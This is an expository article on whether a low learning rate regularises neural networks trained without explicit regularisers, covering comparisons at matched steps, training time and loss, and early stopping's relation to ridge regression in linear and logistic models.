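# Does a low learning rate regularise a neural network that has no explicit regulariser?

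## Background on learning rates, overfitting and regularisation

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a neural network's parameters. Regularisation is anything that limits overfitting, which happens when a model fits chance features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. People usually add an explicit regulariser, such as a penalty on large weights. But many networks do well on new data without one, and one proposed reason is that a low learning rate keeps them simple.

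### Parameters, loss and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. The output also depends on the network's parameters, or weights, a list of often millions of numbers written θ. Training adjusts θ to make the outputs match the known answers on a training set of n examples. The training loss L(θ) measures the mismatch as the average of a penalty ℓᵢ(θ) over the examples i. In classification, the penalty is small when the network gives a high probability to the right class.

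Much of the evidence on learning rates comes from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The test error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies. It estimates the true risk, which is the probability of misclassifying a fresh example from the same source (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*). The generalisation gap is the difference between the true risk and the error on the training set, so a network with no training errors and a test error of 14% has a gap of about 14 percentage points. A small gap does not by itself mean that a network is accurate. A network that guesses at random among the ten classes has no gap, because it is wrong about 90% of the time on both sets.

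### The update rule and its small-step limit

Gradient descent starts from random parameters θ₀ and repeats one update:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, so subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The multiplier η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step is expensive, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch of b examples:

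θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ), summing over the examples i in the batch

One pass through the training set is an epoch. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 128, an epoch takes 391 steps, and 300 epochs take about 117,000 steps. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average but differs from it on any given step, and this difference is called gradient noise.

A loss with a single parameter w shows what η does. Take L(w) = ½w², whose gradient is w, and start at w = 1. Each step multiplies w by (1 − η). Ten steps at η = 0.1 bring w down to 0.349, while ten steps at η = 0.01 only bring it to 0.904. Give the lower rate ten times as many steps, though, and it reaches 0.366, almost the same place. A thousand steps at η = 0.001 reach 0.368. What these three longer runs have in common is the product ηk of learning rate and number of steps, the training time, which equals 1 in each. (Raising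 η has a limit of its own: at η = 2.5 every step multiplies w by −1.5, and the loss grows.)

As η shrinks and the number of steps grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve, gradient flow:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

In the example, gradient flow gives w = e⁻ᵗ, which is 0.368 at t = 1. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats gradient flow as an idealisation of small-step gradient descent rather than a different algorithm. Gradient flow leaves out the effects of finite steps, so any benefit that depends on those effects disappears as the learning rate approaches zero.

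### Many ways to fit the same data

Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, notes that fitting the training data is then rarely the hard part. Typically a great many settings of θ bring the training loss to zero or close to it, and a network that reaches any of them is said to interpolate the data.

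Zhao's smallest example has two parameters and one equation, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. It can be read as a linear model with a single training example, with input (1, 2) and correct output 1. The settings (1, 0), (0, ½) and (⅕, ⅖) all fit it exactly, as does every other point on the line through them. For a new input, (2, 1), the three settings predict 2, 0.5 and 0.8. The training loss is zero for all three, so it gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another.

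*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) makes the same point with polynomials. Many high-order polynomials pass through a set of points that lie on a straight line, and most of them swing up and down between the points. If the fitting procedure also penalises the higher-order coefficients, it selects the straight line, even though the model could have produced any of the others. So when a model can fit its training data exactly, its performance on new data depends on something besides the fit, which may be a penalty, the starting point or the path that training took.

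### Explicit and implicit regularisation

An explicit regulariser is a technique added to training to limit overfitting. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, which for plain SGD is equivalent to adding a multiple of the sum of their squares to the loss. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the training data, such as randomly cropped images.

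Implicit regularisation is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others without an explicit regulariser. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. The paper assumes that the trained weights minimise L + R, where L is the training loss and R is an implicit penalty. At a minimum the two gradients must cancel, so −∇L = ∇R. The method computes −∇L and fits a formula for R whose gradient matches it. When gradient descent stops before the loss has converged, the method recovers a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as theory predicted.

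That case gives up some fit to the training data, but others give up none. Sterkenburg and colleagues follow Belkin and colleagues in reserving the word "regularisation" for methods that trade away fit, and they call a tendency that only selects among perfect fits an "inductive bias". Both are commonly called implicit regularisation, but the difference matters for learning rates. A low rate might leave the training data partly unfitted, or it might fit them fully and affect only which perfect fit training finds. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the other. Neither implies a benefit, because, as Zhao stresses, a procedure can favour some solutions without those solutions being good.

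### The random-label experiment

Classical learning theory bounds the generalisation gap using the capacity of a model class, roughly its ability to fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is limited, a good fit to the training set is evidence of a good fit to other data. Large networks were hard to reconcile with this theory well before the current debate. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the problem back at least to work by Bartlett in 1996 and by Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014. Neyshabur and colleagues found that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size at which training error reached zero.

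Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the problem hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same hyperparameters. Although the random labels had no relationship to the images, the networks fitted them almost perfectly after somewhat longer training. The figures below are percentages, all from runs without random cropping.

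| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels, weight decay | Test accuracy, real labels, no explicit regulariser | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

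The small Inception network has about 33 parameters for every training image. It can memorise 50,000 meaningless labels, but when trained on real labels without weight decay or cropping, it still classifies 85.75% of new images correctly. Weight decay adds 0.28 points and cropping adds more; with both, accuracy is 89.05%. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, removing every explicit regulariser reduced a larger network's accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%, where chance is 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. Networks can generalise without it, but the ImageNet result shows that regularisers can still make a good deal of difference to how well they do so.

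The result weakens explanations based on capacity. A bound that holds for every function a network can realise must also cover the memorised functions, so it has to allow a gap between training and test error as wide as the one on random labels. Such a bound cannot explain the small gap on real labels. The network, algorithm and learning-rate schedule were the same for both kinds of label, so the schedule alone cannot explain the good result on real images either, and any benefit from the learning rate must also depend on the data.

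However, the experiment removed explicit regularisation without testing the effect of low learning rates. The small Inception network started at η = 0.1 and the other two at 0.01. All three used momentum, which adds a share of earlier updates to each new one, and a learning rate that fell by 5% every epoch. The experiment did not determine how much of the remaining performance came from the step size.

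### How researchers see the puzzle now

Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that as a model grows, its test error can fall, rise until the model is just large enough to interpolate the training data, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. According to a summary by Sterkenburg and colleagues in August 2026, the usual explanation is that large models can fit the training data perfectly in many ways and that training tends towards the simple fits, where "simple" may mean small weights or a smooth function. They think this explanation is incomplete. They know of classical theorems that relate the simplicity of a whole class of models to its generalisation gap, but of none that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model, so the claim that simple fits predict better remains an assumption about the world or the data.

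Wilson finds the situation much less mysterious. He relies on bounds that give more prior weight to models with short descriptions, and that guarantee a small gap between training and test error for any model that fits the data and compresses well. One such bound, for a network with millions of parameters, limits its error on CIFAR-10 to 16.6% with at least 95% probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that the bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to compress well under the chosen prior, which again assumes something about the learning problem. Both sides accept that a flexible model with a preference for suitable solutions can interpolate and still generalise, but they disagree about how much remains to be explained.

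For learning rates, the more important disagreement is about where a network's bias towards solutions that generalise comes from. If it came mainly from the optimiser, the step size would be a likely contributor. Wilson argues that the optimiser's bias is not necessary, because parameter settings that fit the training data and generalise take up far more volume than those that fit it and fail to generalise. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who sampled parameters at random until they found a low training loss and got networks competitive with those trained by SGD.

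*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that a network can generalise without explicit regularisation even when the procedure involves no learning rate. The theorem concerns a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn uniformly at random from all bounded settings that fit n training examples. If some smaller network of width w and depth d explains the data, the error of the random draw is, with high probability, at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For example, if W = 1,000 and D = 10, the network has roughly ten million weights. If a network with w = 10 and d = 2 explains the data, wdWD is 200,000, and the number of examples needed scales with that figure rather than with the number of weights. The small network can be embedded in the large one in so many ways that a random draw is unlikely to generalise poorly. Nobody could run such a sampler on a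 large network, so the theorem does not describe how networks are trained in practice.

A low learning rate is therefore unlikely to be the basic reason why networks generalise. It could still change test accuracy by many percentage points, which is the effect in dispute.

### Two opposite intuitions

One intuition is that small steps protect against overfitting. Networks usually start from small random weights, which make them compute a fairly simple function. Training can make this function more complex only by moving the weights, and K steps at learning rate η move them by at most ηKG, where G is the largest gradient norm during training. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.001 with K fixed lowers this limit a hundredfold if the gradients are of similar size. On this view, a network trained with a low learning rate stays close to its simple start and becomes only as complex as the data require. However,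 this argument depends on keeping K fixed. If training continues until the network fits the data, K grows as η falls, and the limit need not shrink.

The opposite intuition, that small steps make overfitting worse, relies on the questionable assumption that the fit nearest the network's starting point is poor. An overparameterised network has good and bad fits all around it. On this view, small steps lead training to the nearest fit, however poor, whereas larger and noisier steps would carry it past narrow or accidental solutions to a more robust one.

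Both intuitions assume that small steps leave a network tied to where it began, but they disagree about whether this helps. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested the shared assumption. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using plain SGD with a low initial learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128 for 300 epochs. They varied only the scale of the random starting weights, with ten runs per setting. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left this spread almost unchanged, so the weaker networks had not simply been trained for too short a time.

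On this evidence, a low learning rate leaves a network's result dependent on its initial weights, which can make it respectable or bad. Higher rates reduced this dependence. At a batch size of 16, the gap between the best and worst initial weight scales was 22.8 points with an initial learning rate of 0.001, 9.7 points with 0.01 and 4.5 points with 0.1. The comparison is imperfect because the networks contained normalisation layers, which make each step relatively smaller when the weights are larger. The worst runs may therefore have had the lowest effective learning rates.

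## Four ways to compare a low learning rate with a high one

Anyone who compares two learning rates has to choose when to measure the networks, as Das and colleagues did, because the runs progress at different speeds. The claim that a low learning rate regularises means something different for each choice. Unlike dropout, a learning rate can't be removed from training, so a low rate can only regularise relative to a higher one.

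### Steps, training time, loss and convergence

Two training runs use the same network, starting weights and batch size, but one has a learning rate of η = 0.1 and the other η = 0.01. After k = 1,000 steps, their training times ηk are 100 and 10. The run with the lower rate reaches a training time of 100 after 10,000 steps.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Steps at η = 0.1 and η = 0.01 | What can still differ |
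|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of steps | k, and so the computation and the data seen | 1,000 and 1,000 | Training time, training loss, the function learned |
| Same training time | ηk | 1,000 and 10,000 | Effects of finite steps and gradient noise; the computation |
| Same training loss | L, at a chosen threshold | As many as each needs | Training time, and which function has that loss |
| Training to convergence | L, at or near its lowest value | As many as each needs, often very many | Which of the many fits training finds |

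People who change only η in a training script compare runs with the same number of steps. The slow run has then gone a tenth as far, so it usually fits the data less well. Much of the theory that favours low rates applies to this comparison. Zhao presents a stability argument that goes back to Hardt, Recht and Singer. In it, two SGD runs draw examples in the same order from training sets that differ in one example. The runs stay identical until the replaced example comes up, and a small η keeps the resulting drift small. If the final networks barely differ, no single example has much influence, so the gap between training and test loss must be small on average. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, unlike those of neural networks) and steps that are not too large, the bound on this gap is proportional to the sum of the step sizes divided by n, which for a constant rate is ηk/n. After 1,000 steps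 the bound is ten times smaller at η = 0.01 than at η = 0.1, but after 10,000 steps at 0.01 it is as large as after 1,000 steps at 0.1.

Matching the training time removes this head start. If both rates are small enough, the runs end up in nearly the same place, as in the one-parameter example, but the lower rate takes ten times as many steps. Any remaining difference comes from the finite size of the steps, including the greater effect of gradient noise when steps are larger. For example, gradient descent at η = 0.1 cannot settle where the loss has a curvature above 2/η = 20, while at η = 0.01 the limit is 200. *Taking a Big Step* (2025), a study of the training objective behind diffusion image generators, comes close to matching training times. It pairs a rate of 2 with 20,000 epochs and a rate of 0.05 with a million, so rate times epochs is 40,000 and 50,000. In *Simulating the Implicit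 Effect of Learning Rates in Gradient Descent*, Goldwaser, Mlodozeniec and Ge use a smaller rate to simulate a larger one while keeping performance constant, which separates the rate's effect on generalisation from its effect on speed.

One way is to stop every run at the same training loss, however long that takes. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and stopped each one when its cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, reached a set value. They noticed that, after a fixed number of epochs, networks that optimised faster fitted the data more closely, and the training loss alone could then predict much of the difference in generalisation. They matched cross-entropy rather than training error because the error is noisier and can't be used to distinguish between networks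 once it reaches zero. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, compare learning rates in the same way, using identical starting weights and the whole training set in every batch. They point out that moving the loss threshold is itself a form of early stopping, so a matched-loss comparison still involves early stopping.

Training to convergence at each rate shows which of the solutions that fit the training data perfectly each rate reaches. This comparison shows *implicit regularisation* in the strict sense most clearly, which is why *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) trains its networks to zero training error without any explicit regulariser. The solution can depend on the rate even in tiny models. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) finds that, in a two-layer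 linear network with one input and one output, gradient descent with finite steps ends at smaller weights and lower curvature than gradient flow does. *Mind the Drift* (2026) likewise finds that gradient flow describes which solution is reached well at small rates, and that training at larger rates can depart from it.

Training to convergence is difficult. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so in practice "converged" means that the loss is below some low threshold, and runs with a low learning rate may not reach it. In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) trained for 6,400 epochs at a batch size of 32, about ten million steps, but warned that their networks might not have fully converged, particularly at small learning rates.

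### When to call an effect regularisation

Definitions of regularisation vary. Kukačka, Golkov and Cremers (2017), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, quote a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues that defines it as any change to a learning algorithm "intended to reduce its test error but not its training error". They think this too narrow, since weight decay also lowered the training error in AlexNet, an influential image classifier. They prefer to count any supplementary technique that aims at better results on the test set. That is too broad for learning rates, because it would include a rate that only trains the network faster. Defining regularisation by intention also suits learning rates poorly, because people mostly choose them to make training work. *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018) does not require intention for implicit regularisation. It counts any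 reduction in overfitting due to the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm, provided that nobody designed the feature to limit the model's capacity.

A workable criterion for learning rates keeps the condition on training fit and leaves out the intention. One rate regularises relative to another, under a stated comparison, if it gives a lower test error or a simpler function while fitting the training data equally well or worse. The condition on fit excludes gains that come from better optimisation. It would also exclude weight decay in AlexNet, which reduced training error. But when an effect improves both training and test results, those results alone cannot show how much of the improvement is regularisation, and a further comparison at matched loss is needed.

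Calling one network simpler than another requires a stated measure, because different measures can rank the same networks differently. When Matveev and colleagues raised the learning rate beyond a critical value, the curvature at the end of training fell and the size of the weights grew. The low-rate network was therefore simpler by weight size but less simple by curvature. Simplicity also does not guarantee accuracy, since in their experiments the network with the smallest weights never had the lowest test error.

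A more demanding test, from Rudoler and colleagues, is to remove the feature under study, train again with an explicit penalty in its place and check whether this gives the same weights. The test requires a way to train without the feature, and for a learning rate the closest is gradient flow.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the high-rate run reaches 99% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy, while the low-rate run reaches 80% and 78%. The generalisation gap is 2 points instead of 14, but the low-rate network is less accurate on both sets. If its weights are also smaller, one could call the low rate an excessively strong regulariser, like weight decay set far too high. Training the low-rate network for longer would test this explanation. If its test accuracy rises along with its training accuracy, the run was unfinished, and its small gap was not a sign of better generalisation.

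Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) encountered this case in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, which studied recipes that slow down some layers of a network. Across 21 combinations of experiment, architecture and base rate, each trained for 10 epochs, changes in test accuracy correlated almost perfectly with changes in training loss (r = −0.996). They concluded that the recipes affected optimisation and not regularisation. One control cut the whole network's rate by the recipes' average factor. From η = 0.01, the cut lowered test accuracy in all six architectures, by 2.9 points on average. From η = 0.1, it raised test accuracy in four of the six, and the average change across all six was a gain of 1.8 points. So whether a lower rate helps depends on the original rate. At 100 epochs the training losses had almost converged to the same value, and the remaining differences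 in test accuracy tracked the generalisation gap instead, though only three architectures ran for that long. All these runs used dropout.

Their results also show how much the choice of baseline matters. On the ConvNeXt architecture, the layerwise recipe beat an untuned baseline by 3.4 points but lost to a tuned one by 2.37. A low rate should be considered better only if it beats a well-tuned high rate.

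The slow run can also be worse on the training data and better on the test data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, trained networks on a synthetic task for a fixed number of epochs with an adaptive optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step, and with weight decay held constant. Raising the rate from 0.00003 to 0.0003 cut the final training loss from 0.208 to 0.003. The test loss that the worst 5% of examples exceed went up from 1.108 to 2.689. By the criterion the low rate regularised, under a comparison at equal epochs. (The caveat is that this measures the tail of the test loss. A network can become more confident in its existing mistakes, which raises the loss, without making any new ones.)

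They then compared three rates at the point where each had a training loss of about 0.3. The same test measure was now between 1.01 and 1.03 for all three. The low rate did help, but stopping the fast run earlier could have given the same benefit. The comparison is limited because a training loss of 0.3 is far from a full fit. The slowest run ended at 0.208, and runs can only be compared at a loss that all of them reached.

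Sometimes the run with the higher learning rate fits the training data worse and predicts better. On CIFAR-10, Smith, Dherin and colleagues found the best test accuracy at a rate of 2⁻⁶, about 0.016, and the best training accuracy at one-sixteenth of that rate. By the same criterion, the higher rate regularises here, although those runs also used weight decay and data augmentation.

Finally, two runs can reach the same training loss but learn different functions. A squared loss determines the overall size of the errors but not how they are spread across examples, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues stress. With two training examples, errors of 0.3 and 0.4 give the loss (0.3² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.0625, and so do errors of 0.5 and 0. Even at zero loss, when both networks fit every training example exactly, their predictions on other inputs may differ. If one learning rate gives a lower test error at the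 same training loss, it regularises by the criterion, though Sterkenburg and colleagues would call this an inductive bias.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network of about 814,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs without explicit regularisation. Every SGD run reaches 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy is 85.52% at η = 0.005 and 83.27% at η = 0.10. The learning rate may not explain this difference, because the batch size is also different, at 32 in one run and 2,048 in the other.

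### Batch size and the best epoch

In E epochs over n examples with batches of size b, SGD takes k = En/b steps. The training time is therefore

ηk = En · (η/b)

For a fixed number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the training time (the learning rate times the number of steps) unless the rate doubles too. In the runs just described, the batch size grew 64-fold and the rate only 20-fold, so the large-batch run covered less than a third of the training time. The strength of the gradient noise also depends on the ratio η/b, so the noise changed. Between batch sizes of 128 and 1,024, the rate grew in proportion, from 0.01 to 0.08, and test accuracy fell by only about half a point, from 84.72% to 84.17%. Most of the low rate's apparent advantage came from runs where the ratio changed.

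A study of the learning rate should therefore hold the batch size fixed and let η/b change with η. If the batch size has to change for another reason, such as speed, the rate should scale with it, though this works only up to a point. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tuned the rate at every batch size on CIFAR-10 and found that, for SGD without momentum, the best rate grew in proportion to the batch size up to about 512 and then stopped growing. Training for the same number of steps does not make batch sizes interchangeable either. After 9,765 steps, a batch size of 2,048 gave a training loss of 0.058 and a test accuracy of 94.9%, while 16,384 gave a lower training loss, 0.019, but also a lower test accuracy, 92.5%.

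Comparisons of learning rates also need to account for momentum. With learning rate η and momentum coefficient m, small steps add up as if the rate were η/(1 − m), so η = 0.1 with m = 0.9 behaves roughly like η = 1 without momentum.

The last decision is which epoch to report. A common choice is the one with the highest test accuracy, which Smith, Dherin and colleagues used in the sweep described above. This is early stopping on the test set. If a fast run peaks at epoch 40 and then overfits for another 260 epochs, its score is the one from epoch 40. The comparison therefore hides any protection the slow run got from not reaching the overfitting stage, because early stopping protects the fast run in the same way.

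Reporting the maximum also favours noisy runs. If 300 independent readings scatter around a constant accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest will be almost 0.9 points above it on average. Higher rates tend to make test accuracy vary more between epochs, so they benefit more. It is safer to choose the epoch using a validation set, kept out of both training and testing, and to report test accuracy at both that epoch and the final one. A large difference between the two accuracies at the high rate, and a small one at the low rate, would suggest that the low rate was acting as early stopping.

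## Small steps and a fixed number of them: early stopping

In linear regression, we can calculate exactly what a training run has learned after a given number of steps. The calculation gives the strongest argument that a low learning rate regularises, and shows which part of the effect is due to the rate.

### What k steps fit

Linear regression predicts an output as a weighted sum of input features. With n training examples, inputs in the rows of a matrix X and correct outputs in a vector y, the usual loss is L(w) = (1/2n)‖y − Xw‖². Its curvature is the same everywhere and equals the matrix XᵀX/n. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its eigenvector. The larger λ is, the more the inputs vary in that direction and the more tightly the data constrain the weight along it.

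Along one eigendirection, gradient descent changes a single number. Let ŵ be the value that fits the training data best and wₖ the value after k steps. The gradient is λ(wₖ − ŵ), so

wₖ₊₁ − ŵ = (1 − ηλ)(wₖ − ŵ)

Each step multiplies the remaining distance by (1 − ηλ). A run that starts from zero has the whole distance ŵ to cover, and after k steps it has reached

wₖ = [1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ] ŵ

The term in brackets is the fraction of the direction that the run has fitted. It rises steadily from 0 towards 1 as long as η is below 1/λ for the largest eigenvalue λ.

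For comparison, ridge regression adds an explicit penalty (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss. Setting the new gradient to zero gives λ(w − ŵ) + αw = 0, so ridge fits the fraction λ/(λ + α) of ŵ. Both formulas give smaller fractions when λ is small. The table shows the fractions for a strong direction and a weak one.

| Procedure | ηk | Fraction fitted, λ = 1 | Fraction fitted, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps at η = 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
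| 100 steps at η = 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 steps at η = 0.01 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.095 |
| Ridge, α = 0.1 | – | 0.91 | 0.091 |
| Ridge, α = 1 | – | 0.50 | 0.010 |

Cutting the learning rate tenfold at a fixed 100 steps regularises quite strongly, but taking ten times as many steps undoes the effect almost completely. In the weak direction, the two runs with ηk = 10 differ by about 0.00004. The regularisation therefore depends on the training time ηk, not on η alone. Fitting 95% of the weak direction takes a training time of about 300, which is 3,000 steps at η = 0.1 and 30,000 at η = 0.01.

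### When an unfinished fit predicts better

Leaving a direction unfitted helps only if what remains there is mostly noise. Suppose that the outputs contain random noise of variance σ². The best-fitting value ŵ then scatters around the true coefficient with variance σ²/(nλ), so it is least reliable where λ is small. The expected squared error in one direction has two parts:

(unfitted fraction)² × (true coefficient)² + (fitted fraction)² × σ²/(nλ)

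With n = 100, σ² = 1 and a true coefficient of 0.5 in both directions of the table, the noise variance is 0.01 in the strong direction and 1 in the weak one. Training to convergence gives a total error of 1.01, nearly all of it noise from the weak direction. Stopping after a hundred steps cuts the error to 0.22 at η = 0.1 and 0.28 at η = 0.01. The slower run does slightly worse because it has also left a third of the strong direction unlearned, even though the estimate there is reliable.

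If the true coefficient in the weak direction is 2 instead, the converged run still has an error of 1.01, but 100 steps at η = 0.1 now give an error of 3.29. Whether early stopping helps therefore depends on the data, in particular on whether the weak directions hold more noise than signal.

### How close stopping comes to ridge

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) trace the idea that early stopping resembles adding a penalty to work on inverse problems in the 1970s, and note that neural network researchers were already stopping early in 1989. They also compare gradient flow at time t with ridge regression at α = 1/t, measuring risk as the expected squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. They show that the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge for any t, inputs and true coefficients.

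The constant comes from comparing the two fractions. With x = tλ, ridge leaves 1/(1 + x) of a direction unfitted and gradient flow leaves e⁻ˣ, which is never more. Gradient flow fits 1 − e⁻ˣ, which is at most 1.2985 times ridge's x/(1 + x). So early stopping never loses more signal than ridge, and it lets in at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as much noise. If both methods are tuned optimally and the true coefficients favour no particular direction, the ratio of early stopping's average risk to ridge's lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, it was 1.0036.

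Ali and colleagues also give the exact penalty under which the weights after k steps of gradient descent are the solution. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the penalty's strength is λ/((1 − ηλ)⁻ᵏ − 1). After 100 steps at η = 0.1, that is 0.095 in the weak direction of the example and 0.00003 in the strong one, whereas ridge would apply 0.1 to both. Early stopping therefore penalises the directions where the data are informative less than ridge does.

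Rudoler and colleagues tested gradient matching, their method of inferring a hidden penalty from the leftover gradient, against this formula. They generated regression data with 1,000 examples and 10 features and stopped gradient descent at step 500. The predicted penalty is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 free entries, but one trained model gives only ten equations, one for each weight. They therefore used ten models trained on separate datasets to recover the matrix. A simpler penalty with ten free entries, estimated from a single run, did not match the theoretical matrix, but training with it and without early stopping produced the same weights as the stopped run. A penalty with one adjustable number shrank towards zero as training went on, as the formula predicts.

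These results are all for linear regression. In deep networks, they applied the method to dropout rather than early stopping, and a single ridge penalty explained only a small share of the leftover gradient. Retraining with the fitted penalty in place of dropout did not reproduce the original test performance. The experiment therefore confirms the theory of early stopping for linear regression, where it had already been proved, but leaves open what penalty, if any, early stopping amounts to in a deep network.

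### Can stopping beat the penalty?

Two recent papers appear to contradict each other. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient descent without a penalty cannot match optimally tuned ridge, even with the best stopping point, except in degenerate cases. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, prove that well-stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor and is sometimes much better.

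Both are right, because they assume different things about the true coefficients and use different standards of "worse". Stark and Steinberger draw the coefficients at random with no preferred direction. Under that assumption no estimator can beat ridge with the right α. To tie with it, a stopped run would have to fit the same fraction as ridge in every direction. The curves 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ and λ/(λ + α) cross at no more than one positive value of λ, so a tie is impossible if there are two different positive eigenvalues. The gap can still be tiny, as the ratio of 1.0036 in the earlier simulation shows, and a gap that small is consistent with a result that holds up to a constant factor.

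Wu and colleagues allow the true coefficients to point in any direction. When they lie mostly along the strong directions, ridge is at a disadvantage. In the table above, ridge with α = 0.1 leaves 9% of the strong direction unfitted, while the stopped run leaves about 0.003%. Ridge can reduce its 9% only by lowering α, which admits more noise from the weak directions. This disadvantage grows with the amount of data. Wu and colleagues consider problems whose eigenvalues fall as i⁻ᵃ, and use a number r that increases as the signal becomes more concentrated in the strong directions. When r is above 1, the risk of ridge falls no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), while stopped gradient descent achieves n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)). For a = 2 and r = 2, the exponents are −0.80 and −0.89. Leaving constants aside, the stopped run's risk is lower by a factor of 2.3 at ten thousand examples and 3.4 at a million.

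Stark and Steinberger also compare training with and without a penalty. Without one, the error first falls and then rises as training continues, which is why people stop early. With the optimal ridge penalty and a small enough step, the error falls at every iteration, so stopping early only makes the model less accurate. An explicit regulariser can therefore replace early stopping completely, at least when the signal has no preferred direction.

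In one setting, the learning rate itself is the regularisation strength. Wu and colleagues also study SGD that sees each example once, with a rate that decays over the run. The number of examples fixes the number of steps, so only the initial rate η is left to tune, and 1/(ηN) acts as the ridge penalty, with N = n/log n. Lowering η lets in less noise but leaves more signal unfitted. One pass of SGD can do better than full-batch gradient descent. Wu and colleagues construct a family of problems, with or without noise, where all the signal lies in one of at least n² directions. On these problems, one pass of SGD has an error of order (log n)/n, while full-batch gradient descent does no better than order n^(−0.2), no matter when it stops.

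### Classification, where the finished run can be useless

Running gradient descent to the end reduces accuracy somewhat with a squared loss, but in classification the harm can be unlimited. Logistic regression turns the weighted sum wᵀx into a probability for one of two classes. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the weighted sum, counted as positive if it favours the correct class. If there are more features than examples, some w usually classifies the whole training set correctly. Doubling that w always lowers the training loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow for ever, while their direction settles on the classifier with the largest margin.

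In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study how continued training affects predictions when the labels are partly random, so that no classifier can get every new example right. As the weights grow, the probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the loss rises on each new example on the wrong side of the boundary. An example with m = −5 has a loss of about 5, which rises to about 10 when the weights double. The test loss therefore goes to infinity as the training loss goes to zero. If training stops at the right moment, the test loss instead approaches the lowest possible value as the number of training examples grows, and the probabilities approach the true ones.

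A loss of this kind penalises overconfidence, so it can be high even when the decisions are good. Wu and colleagues therefore also analyse the error rate, which the length of w does not affect. For a class of problems with sparse true weights, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to its fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy.

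A practitioner could not calculate the stopping time in these theorems, because it depends on the true weights. It is best read as the time that perfect tuning would find. The run stops when its training loss drops to the level that the true weights (or a truncated version of them) would have on the same data. The guarantee therefore holds for any learning rate η below a fixed limit, though a slower run takes longer to reach it.

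### Why only the sum of the steps counts

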